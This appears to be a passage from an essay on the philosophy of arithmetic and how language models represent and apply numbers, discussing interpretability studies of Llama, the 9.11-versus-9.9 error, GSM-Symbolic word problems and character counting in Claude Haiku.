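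A better reason to keep the criterion is that if a state can't be wrong, then whenever it departs from the sum we can say that it correctly represents some other quantity, just as we could say that the faulty Pentium was correctly quividing. For Llama's state to represent the sum, it must be possible for the state to be 29 when it should be 30. A clear example would be a run in which patching reveals 29, the model answers "May", and changing the state to 30 makes it answer "June". Feucht and colleagues don't report such a run.

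### The same sum in numerals, words and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared sums in symbols, short word problems and Python code in three Llama-3 models. Performance varied widely with the form. For multiplication, Llama-3-8B got 97% right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in words. But the earliest layer at which a probe could read off the answer was the same for all three forms.

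The researchers listed the most important later-layer neurons for each of the three forms, then selected those on all three lists. For addition and subtraction, keeping about 100 to 500 of these per layer and neutralising the other neurons in those layers left the models almost as accurate as before. Neutralising only the shared neurons made them much less accurate. These tests left the earlier layers and the attention mechanism intact, so they show little about how a model reads a story and finds the numbers to add.

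Naganna and colleagues also looked for pairs of numbers that a model handled correctly in one form but not in another. They copied the activity of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one, which repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons repaired almost none. They infer that the failures come from wrong activity in a shared circuit, not from the use of separate circuits.

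The repair supports a slightly weaker claim. If the shared neurons already carry the total, copying them into the failed run supplies the answer. In that case, the repair shows that the last layers read the total in the same way whatever form the question took, but the original mistake may have happened much earlier, for example while the model was processing the story. The repair still comes close to meeting Harding's test for misrepresentation, because correcting a state corrects the answer. Meeting the test would also require a probe or patch that shows which number the faulty state stood for.

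The shared neurons don't all play the same role in every form either. For addition, 54% of them fell under the same headings, such as "responds to a range of totals", in all three forms. The average over the four operations was 31%. Most of the others had only some headings in common across the forms.

A model could reuse neurons merely because the questions look alike. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tested this by varying the signs and the task separately. They asked five open models to calculate expressions such as 2 × 1 + 3, to calculate the same expressions in number words, and to copy them out in words without calculating. For each task they picked the 2.5% of the model's internal connections that mattered most and treated these as its circuit. Then they tried each circuit on the other tasks, feeding all the remaining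 connections with activity from a spoiled version of the question. The circuit's score was

(score with the circuit − score when spoiled) ÷ (score when intact − score when spoiled)

which is 1 if the circuit does as well as the whole model and 0 if it does no better than the spoiled run.

The circuits for numerals and number words overlapped a good deal and had similar profiles across the tasks. Copying out an expression used a noticeably different circuit from calculating it, so the circuit seems to depend more on the task than on the notation. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the circuit for copying could also calculate reasonably well. Kisako and colleagues think it included connections that copying doesn't need. When they limited the circuits in Qwen3-8B to the smallest adequate size, the copying circuits were less useful for other tasks.

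The circuit for word problems fell between those for calculating and for copying. This may suggest that word problems combine arithmetic with the handling of text, but the circuit is poor evidence of how models solve them because it was drawn from runs that mostly failed. The models had to answer at once, and Llama-3.1-8B got only 11.4% of the word problems right, compared with 96.0% of the sums in numerals. Qwen3-8B got 36.8% of the word problems right.

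Both models could almost always identify which part of 6 + 2 × 5 to calculate first, but the circuits for answering that question and for doing the calculation did not fully substitute for each other. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may work on several terms at once instead of step by step. If so, identifying which operation takes precedence and getting the right answer are partly separate abilities in these models, much as Haiku could describe carrying the 1 but apparently did not do it.

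### A tie to the calendar, or a translation?

The clerk could add numerals and count eggs but never connected the two, and a use-based account should require that connection. Llama-3.1-8B does have such a connection. It uses the same mechanism to complete "6 + 8 =" and to work out that six months after August is February, and changing the sum it computes also changes the month it gives.

The connection also limits what the model's numerals could stand for. If they stood for twice their usual values, "Six months after August is February" would mean that February comes twelve months after August, which is false. Because the model uses the same state for 14 in both tasks, there is some reason to extend the usual reading from the calendar questions to the bare sums. But this works only if the other words keep their ordinary meanings. If "month" meant half a month, the sentence would be true even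 with the doubled numerals. So the argument relies on meanings that the model's words get from people, who use calendars, while the model only goes from some words about months to others.

One can also see the calendar questions as translation. On this view, Llama turns August into 8, adds, and turns 14 into February, much as a merchant turns crates into beads on an abacus and then turns the beads back into crates. The middle step is the same whatever the question is about, and it works in tens even though the calendar doesn't. The numbering of the weekdays looks like mere bookkeeping. The October question fits this view especially well, because the model adds correctly to reach 30 but then fails to turn 30 into June. Thomae, who kept calculation separate from application, could have accepted all of this.

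The link to application is also weakest for the most practical questions. Feucht and colleagues asked Llama in which month a pregnant woman will give birth, given the present month and the number of months to go. Llama got 19% of these questions right, compared with 81% of the plain months questions. Silencing the 28 neurons lowered this to 13%, so they probably still contributed. But a person who understood the plain questions would hardly find the pregnancy questions so much harder.

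Still, the fact that one core can do sums about any subject isn't evidence that those sums have no content. Frege wanted a single explanation for all the applications of arithmetic, so he would have expected a system that understood numbers to add hours and months in the same way. Arithmetic is separate from other abilities in people too. Kisako and colleagues cite a 2005 study of patients who had lost much of their grammar but could still calculate, and nobody concludes that these patients' sums were meaningless.

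The disagreement is about how much of the system to count when deciding what a state means. If a network learned only bare sums and developed exactly the same 28 neurons, someone who thinks application gives sums their content would say that 14 means less in that network than in Llama, because nothing there connects 14 to February. A formalist would say that 14 means the same in both, and that Llama has merely learned to translate between months and numbers. Experiments confined to the 28 neurons couldn't settle this, since the two networks would differ only in what comes before and after those neurons.

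## Is 9.11 larger than 9.9? Numerals with more than one use

Llama-3.1-8B uses the same state for 14 in bare sums and in questions about months. But some numerals have two uses that require different answers, and in July 2024 chat models became notorious for getting one such case wrong. On the Chinese singing contest *Singer 2024*, Sun Nan narrowly beat Chanté Moore, with 13.8% of the online votes to her 13.11%. According to The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024), some viewers mocked the ranking, thinking 13.11 was larger. Chatbots made the same mistake. Zhang (2024), in *Large language models, not good mathematicians at least present*, reported that eight of twelve popular models, including GPT-4o, answered wrongly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger.

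### Two ways to order the same numerals

As Zhu Liang (2025) points out in *9.9 vs 9.11*, 9.11 does come after 9.9 if they are software versions, sections of a book or Bible verses. The two orderings treat the point differently. In a decimal, each digit after the point is worth a tenth of what it would be worth one place to the left:

9.11 = 9 + 1/10 + 1/100

9.9 = 9 + 9/10

Two decimals can be compared by adding zeros until both have the same number of digits after the point, then finding the first place from the left where they differ. 9.11 and 9.90 first differ in the tenths place, where 1 is less than 9, so 9.9 is larger.

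In a version number, the point only separates two whole numbers. If we write the version as a pair (m, k), the rule is

(m, k) comes after (m′, k′) if m > m′, or if m = m′ and k > k′

The pair (9, 11) comes after (9, 9) because the first numbers are equal and 11 is more than 9. The same rule puts chapter 9, verse 11 after chapter 9, verse 9. Read as a date, 9.11 is also later than 9.9, whether the month comes first (11 September follows 9 September) or second (9 November follows 9 September).

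The two rules give the same order whenever both numerals have the same number of digits after the point, as 9.11 and 9.12 do. They also differ in ways other than order. The numerals 9.1 and 9.10 stand for the same decimal but different verses, and there is always another decimal between two different decimals, whereas no verse comes between verse 9 and verse 10.

A model's overall score on decimal comparisons is a poor guide to which rule it uses. Suppose we compare each of 9.1, 9.2, ..., 9.9 with each of 9.10, 9.11, ..., 9.99, leaving out the nine pairs that are equal as decimals. The version rule always ranks the longer numeral higher, which is the right decimal answer for 441 of the 801 pairs, or 55%. A model that consistently followed the version rule would score only slightly better than one that guessed. To tell the two models apart, we have to look at which pairs they get wrong.

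### Bible verses in Llama

In October 2024 the research laboratory Transluce investigated the error with Monitor, a tool that shows which of a model's neurons are active on a piece of text and describes what each one usually responds to. When Llama-3.1-8B ranked 9.11 above 9.8, the active neurons included some associated with the September 11 attacks and others with Bible verses. Suppressing these neurons changed the model's answer to 9.8, and suppressing the Bible-verse neurons also improved its accuracy on similar comparisons.

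Suppressing the neurons changed the answer, which supports the explanation that associations with other uses of "9.11" interfere with the comparison. It doesn't show that the neurons apply the rule for ordering verses, because they could respond to biblical text and disturb the comparison in some other way. The natural next test would be to check whether suppressing them also makes the model worse at saying which of two verses comes later, as it should if they apply that rule.

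The name "Bible-verse neuron" also needs some caution. Transluce's descriptions came from a language model with eight billion parameters, which Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They found its descriptions similar in quality to a human expert's on automated measures. But each description summarises the texts on which a neuron is most active, so it may leave out what the neuron does with a question about decimals.

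Others attribute the error to how models read numerals. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model often receives 9.11 as the tokens "9", "." and "11", receives 9.9 as "9", "." and "9", and then compares the last tokens. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) found that models represent a number digit by digit, with a separate circular representation for each digit, rather than by its overall value. This could explain why a model has no single value to compare. But it doesn't explain why the model picks 9.11 as larger, since comparing the digits from left to right gives the right answer.

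### The same question in another format

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answer depends on the prompt's format. The model gave 9.11 as larger than 9.8 when the question came between "Q:" and "A:", and nearly always did so in the standard chat format. When a plain question was followed by "Answer:", it gave 9.8 as the larger number. Sandoval also tested four other pairs. The two rules give different answers for every pair in the table.

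| Pair | Larger as decimals | Later as versions | Model's choice, plain format | Model's choice, "Q:" and "A:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.11 |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | 8.7 | 8.12 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.85 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | 3.4 | 3.25 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | 10.9 | 10.11 | Unclear | 10.11 |

If the "Q:" format made the model switch to ordering versions or verses, it should have chosen 8.12, 7.85 and 3.25 as well. It should also have made those three errors if it was comparing the last tokens. Five pairs are very few, but they suggest that something specific to 9.11 causes errors, which fits the September 11 neurons better than a general switch of rule. The mistake about 10.11 needs another explanation.

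Sandoval then tried to repair the error by copying activity from the plain format into the failing one. Copying whole layers produced gibberish, but copying only the output of the attention mechanism in layer 10 made the model choose 9.8. Copying that output in the other direction made it choose 9.11. The model divides attention in each layer among 32 heads that work in parallel. According to Sandoval, any eight of the even-numbered heads in layer 10 are enough to repair the error, while seven are too few and the odd-numbered heads don't help.

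The dependence on format is easier to believe than the claim about even and odd heads. A head's number is just its position in a list, so there is no obvious reason why it should matter. The repair worked for only one of the two pairs the model got wrong. The paper also reports error rates of 95% and 5%, which are impossible with the ten runs per model it describes, and an appendix gives the "Q:" format as the one that works. Adjusting eight neurons that were more active in the failing format didn't fix the error. This is compatible with Transluce's result, since Sandoval chose the neurons by their activity and Transluce chose them by what they respond to.

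### How newer models answer

Models released in 2026 tend to get the question right. Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Fable 5 all answered no in *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, a poll by the software company Opper. Fable 5 added that people go wrong by treating the numerals as version numbers. Each model answered only once, and the question is so famous that their training data may well include the answer.

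For that reason, the blog post *Which one is larger?* (2025) used 3.11 and 3.9 instead. In August 2025, GPT-5 failed when it answered immediately. When it reasoned first, it replied that 3.9 is the larger decimal but 3.11 is the later version of Python, and asked which was meant. The post concludes that the question was a bad one.

Models still made errors in simple algebra at that time. In *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that the chat version of GPT-5 solved 5.9 = x + 5.11 in only 4 of 50 attempts, while GPT-5 with minimal reasoning solved it in 47. Another user found that the chat version got 5.9 − 5.11 wrong and 5.90 − 5.11 right. The extra zero doesn't change the decimal's value, but it makes the two numerals the same length, so both ordering rules give the same result.

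### False about decimals or true about verses?

When a model outputs "9.11 is larger than 9.9", the output may be a false claim about decimals or a true one about another ordering. Neither the numerals alone nor the theory of borrowed meaning determines which, because people have used "9.11" in both ways.

The user's question often settles which use of the numerals is meant. Somebody who asks which singer got more votes is asking about decimals, while somebody who asks for the later version of Python is asking about version numbers. In a vote of a million people, 13.8% would be 138,000 votes and 13.11% would be 131,100. Even a bare question contains a clue in the word "larger", since we normally call a version newer and a verse later. But the clue is weak enough that GPT-5 could reasonably ask what the blogger meant. A person can also misunderstand a clear question. If a programmer mishears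 a question about votes as one about software and replies "9.11", we might say that she gave a wrong answer while meaning something true.

The text around the answer can show whether this has happened. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) prints Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning about 9.11 and 9.8, which first identifies the task as comparing decimals and then concludes that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. In *Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (2025), GPT-4o's output is that −9.8 is greater than −9.11 because it is closer to zero on the number line. Verses, dates and software versions are never negative, so this claim is not true of them either. By contrast, a much smaller reasoning model quoted in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) compares 8.11 and 8.9 correctly after rewriting 0.9 as 0.90.

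United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* reports that GPT-5 gave x = −0.21 for 10.9 = x + 10.11 in one mode of Microsoft's office software. In another mode, it wrote and ran a short program and gave the correct answer, 0.79. Someone who read the numerals as chapter and verse would count back from verse 11 to verse 9 and answer −2. But −0.21 is exactly 1 less than the correct decimal answer, so the model seems to have been subtracting decimals badly.

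These texts may not describe how the models reached their answers, just as Haiku's remark about carrying the 1 may not have. They still matter to what the answers mean, because a speaker who says she is comparing decimals invites us to judge her by the rule for decimals. When a model prints only "9.11", we have to work out which rule applies from the question alone.

Even if we look inside the model and find that it represents 9.11 as a Bible verse, its answer may still be about decimals, because the cause of a mistake can be different from its subject. A child who says that a quarter is more than a third because 4 is more than 3 has been misled by a fact about whole numbers, but her statement is about fractions, and it is false. Neurons for Bible verses could cause a model's mistake about decimals in the same way. The viewers who thought that Moore had more votes may also have been comparing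 11 with 8, and nobody would say that they were right about something else.

A model's internal state may contain the right answer when its output is wrong. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the larger number 55% of the time, but a probe could identify it from the model's internal activity 95% of the time. Mistral-7B almost always named whichever number came second, although a probe on its activity was 96% accurate. Mistral's wrong answers are therefore hard to explain as correct answers about some other ordering. Yuchi and colleagues didn't test whether the models use the information that the probes found.

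In the 2024 error, the question and the surrounding text both usually indicate that the models said something false about decimals, and the evidence from inside the models mainly helps to explain why. The internal state would deserve more weight if it led the model to treat the numerals as verse numbers throughout the conversation, for example by denying that 9.1 and 9.10 are the same and saying that 9.10 comes right after 9.9.

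### Two games with one set of signs

A supporter of the formal-game view can reply that there are two games. In the decimal game, a player may write "9.11 < 9.9", and in the version game, "9.11 > 9.9". Players can likewise use one set of pieces for chess and for giveaway chess, in which the aim is to lose all one's pieces. A photograph of the board may not show which game they are playing, but this doesn't mean the pieces stand for anything.

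The reply is fair, but something has to determine which game a player is playing. A formalist could add a sign for this, such as "version" or "%", and a rule that the sign fixes which ordering applies. The two games would then be parts of a larger one. Some programming languages similarly require a programmer to declare whether "911" is a whole number or a string of characters.

Language models don't reliably follow such declarations. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models how similar various whole numbers up to 999 were. As a number, 331 is closer to 357 than to 231, but as a string it is closer to 231, which differs from it by one digit rather than two. The models' judgements blended the two kinds of similarity. The number of changed digits alone accounted for about 21% of the variation in the judgements.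 This fell to 16% when the prompt declared the numerals to be integers and rose to 31% when it declared them to be strings, so the declaration changed the blend but didn't remove it.

The formalist might identify the game from the player's other moves. Somebody who writes "9.1 = 9.10" is playing with decimals, and somebody who writes "9.10" immediately after "9.9" is listing versions. This works for a consistent player, but Llama, in the "Q:" format, makes the decimal move for 8.7 and 8.12 and the version move for 9.8 and 9.11. We could say it is playing the decimal game with some illegal moves, or a third game whose rules allow exactly what it does. As with division and quivision, we can't choose between these descriptions from the moves alone.

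People read such numerals according to what they are doing. The contest's organisers wanted to know who had more votes, while a programmer wants to know which release is newer. Application therefore has part of the role Frege wanted it to have, since it explains why we should add a zero to 13.8 before comparing it with 13.11. But a formalist can reply, as with the offside rule, that people's reasons for choosing a game don't give its signs a meaning. The two uses of "9.11" don't refute the formal-game view, but they do show that its supporters can't call a model's answer an illegal move until they have said which game it belongs to, and for the singers' votes only the purpose of the percentages settles that.

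## Word problems and counting

Anyone who knew that the singers' percentages were about votes also knew how to compare them. School word problems call for the same skill on a larger scale, because they describe a situation and leave the solver to decide which calculation fits it. A text-only system that can apply arithmetic should be able to choose the operation that suits a situation and ignore irrelevant numbers. It should also be able to count, the application Frege put first.

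### Oliver's kiwis

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, started from 100 problems in GSM8K, the collection that contains the problem about Janet's eggs. They turned each problem into a template with blanks for the names and numbers, and added conditions, such as requiring a whole-number answer. They filled in each template in 50 ways to make 5,000 problems, then tested 25 models on them. Each prompt included eight solved problems before the question, and the models wrote out their reasoning.

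New names and numbers lowered most scores a little. Gemma2-9B solved 87% of the original problems and 79.1% of the new ones, while GPT-4o fell from 95.0% to 94.9%. Another version of the test, GSM-NoOp, lowered scores much more. Each of its problems has an extra clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. The model has to work out how many kiwis he has.

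He picked 2 × 44 = 88 on Sunday, so he has

44 + 58 + 88 = 190

Llama3-8B subtracted the small kiwis, and so did o1-mini, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Both gave

44 + 58 + (88 − 5) = 185

The arithmetic in this line is correct, but the five small kiwis are among the 88 and still count toward the total. 185 is the number of kiwis Oliver has apart from the five small ones, which is the answer to a different question. Rechecking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the mistake was deciding to subtract the five.

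| Model | Correct, new names and numbers | Correct, with an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

The paper's best-known figure, a drop of up to 65%, apparently comes from comparing Phi-3-mini's score on GSM-NoOp with its 83.7% on the full GSM8K test. The researchers also showed the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause. This made little difference to some models but helped others a lot, including some that were weaker on ordinary problems.

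Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating solutions from their training data rather than reasoning. For example, they noticed that models tended to multiply when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context. In a 1995 study, Mary Hegarty and colleagues found that people who are poor at word problems also pick out numbers and keywords, whereas good problem solvers form a mental model of the situation.

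### Was the extra clause irrelevant?

The first criticisms were about the small drops in accuracy when names and numbers were changed. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, pointed out that the templates could make the arithmetic harder. One original problem has 14 bouncy balls, but its template allows only numbers from 85 to 200. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three additions in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. Only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new problems than on the originals.

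Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and found a significant change in eight. The larger numbers could account for the change in four of those.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that someone who has understood a problem should solve every version of it, so they don't think it makes sense to treat each answer as a toss of a weighted coin. They accept that these drops aren't significant on their critics' assumptions. Their standard seems too strict for people, who can understand long sums and still make mistakes in them. But the dispute doesn't affect the kiwi result, because Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp.

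*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, raises a more serious doubt about GSM-NoOp. Apple hadn't released that test, so the post used new clauses that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for 945 problems. With all of these clauses included, accuracy fell by almost the same amount as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then kept only the 117 clauses it judged did not affect the answer. On the problems with those clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which could be chance.

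One rejected clause said that three of a basketball player's baskets were later "confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which may well change his total. A clause that passed said that four of the boys in a group were siblings of some of the girls. The post argues that people usually have a reason for mentioning a number in a maths problem, so a model that uses the number is making a sensible guess.

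This is convincing for some of the original problems. In one, the task is to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The loaves cost $9 each and the muffins $3, so the intended answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39, and the word "if" might lead a person to do the same. The explanation is less convincing for the problem in which Liam buys school supplies for $291 and wants to know what to pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, although the question includes the word "now". Oliver's problem is also clear, since the question is how many kiwis he has.

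The experiment also has a weakness in how it filtered the clauses. If language models tend to treat small kiwis as not counting, GPT-5.5 would label that clause ambiguous and remove exactly the problems that models get wrong. When Claude Opus did the filtering, it kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drop still disappeared, but Opus is also a language model and could have the same tendency. A better test would be to give the problems to people and count how many subtract the small kiwis.

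Other results for recent models are mixed. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), o3, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 didn't get worse with longer reasoning when problems included irrelevant details chosen to resemble the question closely. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points when word problems in Bangla contained distracting details. They still did much better than ordinary models such as Qwen2.5-3B, which fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one test. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 also used irrelevant details in their calculations, though that test had only 60 problems. Models usually have less training text in Bangla than in English, so some of these errors may come from misreading the problem.

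The 2024 conclusion was therefore too broad to cover the leading models of 2026, which seem to handle clearly irrelevant details. Smaller open models still make errors on problems with such details, and researchers can examine these models' internals to find where the errors arise.

### How Llama comes to choose the wrong operation

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, rebuilt GSM-NoOp with clauses that Claude Opus 4.7 suggested and a person selected. With written reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B solved 95.0% of the ordinary problems and 78.0% of those with a misleading clause. It solved 89.8% when the clause's number appeared in a neutral remark instead, and 94.1% when the neutral remark had no number. The extra number therefore lowers accuracy somewhat by itself, but most of the drop comes from what the clause says.

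Qu and Gomes propose, based partly on psychologists' accounts of how people solve word problems, that Llama solves them in four stages. In Janet's problem, the model would first drop details such as the ducks, then settle on the operations (x − y − z) × u, then fill in 16, 3, 4 and 2, and finally calculate that Janet makes $18. Probes at the point where the model is about to answer fit this order. The story's names and objects were readable until about layer 22 of 80, the numbers became readable at layer 40, and the answer became readable after that.

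A probe for the choice of operations would need a single correct label, but a problem can have several equivalent formulas, so Qu and Gomes used patching. They took problems that Llama solved when the text included a neutral remark but failed when it included a misleading clause. They then copied Llama's activations on the words of the solved version into the failed one. Before layer 22, this restored the right answer's probability almost completely, but by layer 36 it had hardly any effect, presumably because the model had already formed a wrong plan from the text.

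They also found 297 attention heads in these layers whose attention to the misleading clause made the model more or less likely to use it. When they switched these heads off, Llama solved only 2% of the ordinary problems it had previously got right. With 297 heads switched off elsewhere instead, it still solved 98%. In one problem, fog takes 398 minutes to advance 3 miles, so it takes 5,572 minutes to cross a city 42 miles wide. Without the 297 heads, the model worked out the time per mile and then answered 398. Without the other heads, it chose the right operations but miscalculated, answering 5,570. People who didn't know which heads were off classified a sample of the failures. They attributed 91% of those without the 297 heads to wrong or missing operations, compared with 10% of those without the other heads.

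Doubling the output of the 134 heads that counteracted the clause repaired 51% of the failures the clause had caused. Doubling the output of random heads repaired 19%, so part of the improvement was not specific to those 134. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports a related pattern in Qwen3-4B-Thinking. When the model answered wrongly, it paid much more attention to details added to the problem, such as a 46% probability that a cat and a dog have certain weights. This doesn't show that the attention caused the errors.

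These results suggest that Llama chooses an operation separately from carrying it out, and that a misleading clause interferes with the choice. A formalist could call this choice translation, as with August and 8, though it is harder than looking up the number of a month. If five of the kiwis had been rotten and Oliver had thrown them away, 185 would have been correct. The two stories can't be distinguished by a rule about the word "but" or the numeral "5", because they differ in what happened to the fruit. Thomae could answer that this is knowledge of fruit and not of arithmetic. But a solver needs to know that subtraction applies when a collection loses members, which is general knowledge about numbers of the kind Frege thought arithmetic should explain.

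### Knives, plates and number words

A waiter who wants as many knives as plates on a table doesn't have to count either. If he lays one knife beside each plate and has no other knives on the table, the numbers must be equal. Frege used this example to explain when two collections have the same number of members:

#F = #G ↔ the Fs and the Gs can be paired off, one to one, with none left over

Counting means pairing things with number words. Someone who counts eggs says "one" for the first, "two" for the next, and so on, giving each egg exactly one word and always using the words in the same order. If she stops at "five", she has used five words, so there are five eggs. The last word therefore gives the size of the collection, a rule psychologists call the cardinal principle. Young children often learn to count before they grasp this principle. A child may count five toys correctly and then,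 when asked how many there are, count them again.

A language model can count parts of the text it receives, although it can't handle physical objects such as eggs. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this when it continues text with a fixed maximum line width. If the limit is 40 characters, the current line has 34, and the next word needs nine including the space before it, the total would be 43, so the model should start a new line. It has to work this out from tokens, because it doesn't receive individual characters or a running total.

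Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku adds up the lengths of the tokens to get a character count, and that attention heads then use this count to estimate the distance to the end of the line. The possible counts lie along a curve in the model's activity, and different features are active on different parts of it. The researchers compare these features to place cells, nerve cells that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* examines the same task in other models and reports that size alone didn't determine how well a model placed line breaks.

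Haiku finds the number of characters here much as someone might find the number of eggs by adding up how many each box holds, rather than by pairing each character with a number word. But it does use the total as a total, since whether it starts a new line depends on how many characters there are.

### Letters and lists

Models became known for miscounting letters, such as the number of times "r" occurs in "strawberry". A model might receive this word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". To answer, it would have to have learned that these tokens contain "r" once, zero times and twice, and then add these counts to get three. A wrong answer could come from not having learned how the tokens are spelled, much as a person who has only heard a foreign word might miscount its letters. One could test this by putting spaces between the letters, which usually gives each letter its own token.

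Tokenization doesn't explain every failure, though. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) mentions work on letter counting in which a model's early and middle layers contained the correct count and the late layers suppressed it. Models have similar trouble with items that tokenization doesn't hide. When Dai and Fan gave models rows of identical items, a probe recovered the exact count 69% to 96% of the time in the early layers, depending on the model, but its accuracy fell by 20 to 50 percentage points by the last layer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes the same kind of gap.

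Models are only loosely comparable to the child who counts the toys correctly but can't say how many there are, because a probe can find a count that the model doesn't use, as Dai and Fan's edits suggested. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* also argues that failures to count listed items have several causes, so there may be no single principle that models lack.

A model can also count in writing by going through a list and putting a numeral beside each item. This is counting in the ordinary sense, since each item gets one numeral and the last numeral is the answer. Written steps help models count in long texts, and *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) examines how.

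Counting things in pictures is much harder for language models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes three counting tasks, such as counting the separate regions in an image, with five questions each. Six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, together got 10 of their 90 answers right, while three people averaged 14.7 out of 15. The models may have failed to see where one region ended and the next began, but deciding what counts as one thing is part of counting. In a written list, the items are already separated.

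### Is a described kiwi only more text?

Someone could accept all these results and still deny that a language model has ever applied arithmetic, because Oliver's kiwis reach the model as words and it replies with more words. Mirzadeh and colleagues mention a similar argument, John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following rules for the characters, and argued that he wouldn't understand his own answers, however good they were. Similarly, word problems might just add more signs and rules to the game Frege's player had at the blackboard.

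But people also apply arithmetic to situations they know only from reports. An accountant can work out a company's stock from invoices without seeing it, and a historian can work out a king's age from two dates. A pupil who solves the kiwi problem has no kiwis in front of her either, and Oliver is fictional. If her sum is an application of arithmetic, then applying arithmetic doesn't require the counted objects to be present.

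The objector can answer that the accountant could go to the warehouse and count, and that the pupil learned what "five" means by counting real things. This answer is good because the examples show only that a particular application doesn't require contact with the things, not that somebody could apply arithmetic without ever having had such contact. On the theory of borrowed meaning, the model's sentence "Oliver has 190 kiwis" is still about kiwis, because other people have dealt with them. The objection therefore matters only to someone who thinks the model's own use of numerals must connect them with things.

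Even then, the objection leaves out that text consists of things as well as describing them. If a user pastes in a list of 23 names and asks how many there are, the names are in front of the model just as eggs are in front of a shopkeeper. The characters on Haiku's line are also there without anyone having to report them. This is a narrow range of things, and models often miscount them. But Frege insisted that we can count anything, including ideas and events, so he could hardly deny that counting characters applies arithmetic if counting eggs does.

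### Deleting thirteen files

Many models can also use tools. The model writes a command, and other software carries it out and returns the result as text. This lets a model count the files in a folder, change a program or move money between accounts. If a user asks it to leave 10 files in a folder that contains 23, it has to delete 13. Deleting only 12 would leave 11.

This connection is stronger than the one between Llama's sums and the calendar, which relied on "month" keeping its ordinary meaning. If the model's numerals stood for twice their usual values, "I deleted 13 files" would mean it had deleted 26, which would be false because only 13 are gone from the folder. The command works because programmers designed the software to treat "13" as thirteen, so the model still depends on a meaning that people gave the numeral. But the number of files left doesn't depend on how anybody reads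 the model's words.

Searle considered a similar case, in which the room is inside a robot with a camera and moving limbs. He answered that the camera would only give the man more symbols. One can say the same about the result of a command, which reaches the model as text. But a person's brain receives only nerve impulses, and she can still count eggs. On a use-based account, what a system does with its signals matters much more than the form in which they arrive.

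Długosz and colleagues asked models to answer word problems by writing a short Python program, which the researchers then ran. When Python did the calculations, larger numbers no longer made a significant difference to the scores. For Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the drop in scores on problems with new names and numbers was no longer significant either. Phi-2 had apparently been choosing suitable operations but making mistakes in carrying them out. This won't hold for every model, since Długosz and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shrestha and colleagues in which larger numbers also made models' reasoning worse.

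But these programs only calculated with numbers from the stories and didn't act on anything. A more informative test would be to give a model a folder of invoices and ask it to pay what is owed. It would have to add the amounts and ignore the dates and invoice numbers, and we could check the account to see whether it had. If it did this reliably, and noticed and corrected payments that didn't match, we would have good evidence that it uses numbers to deal with things outside the conversation.

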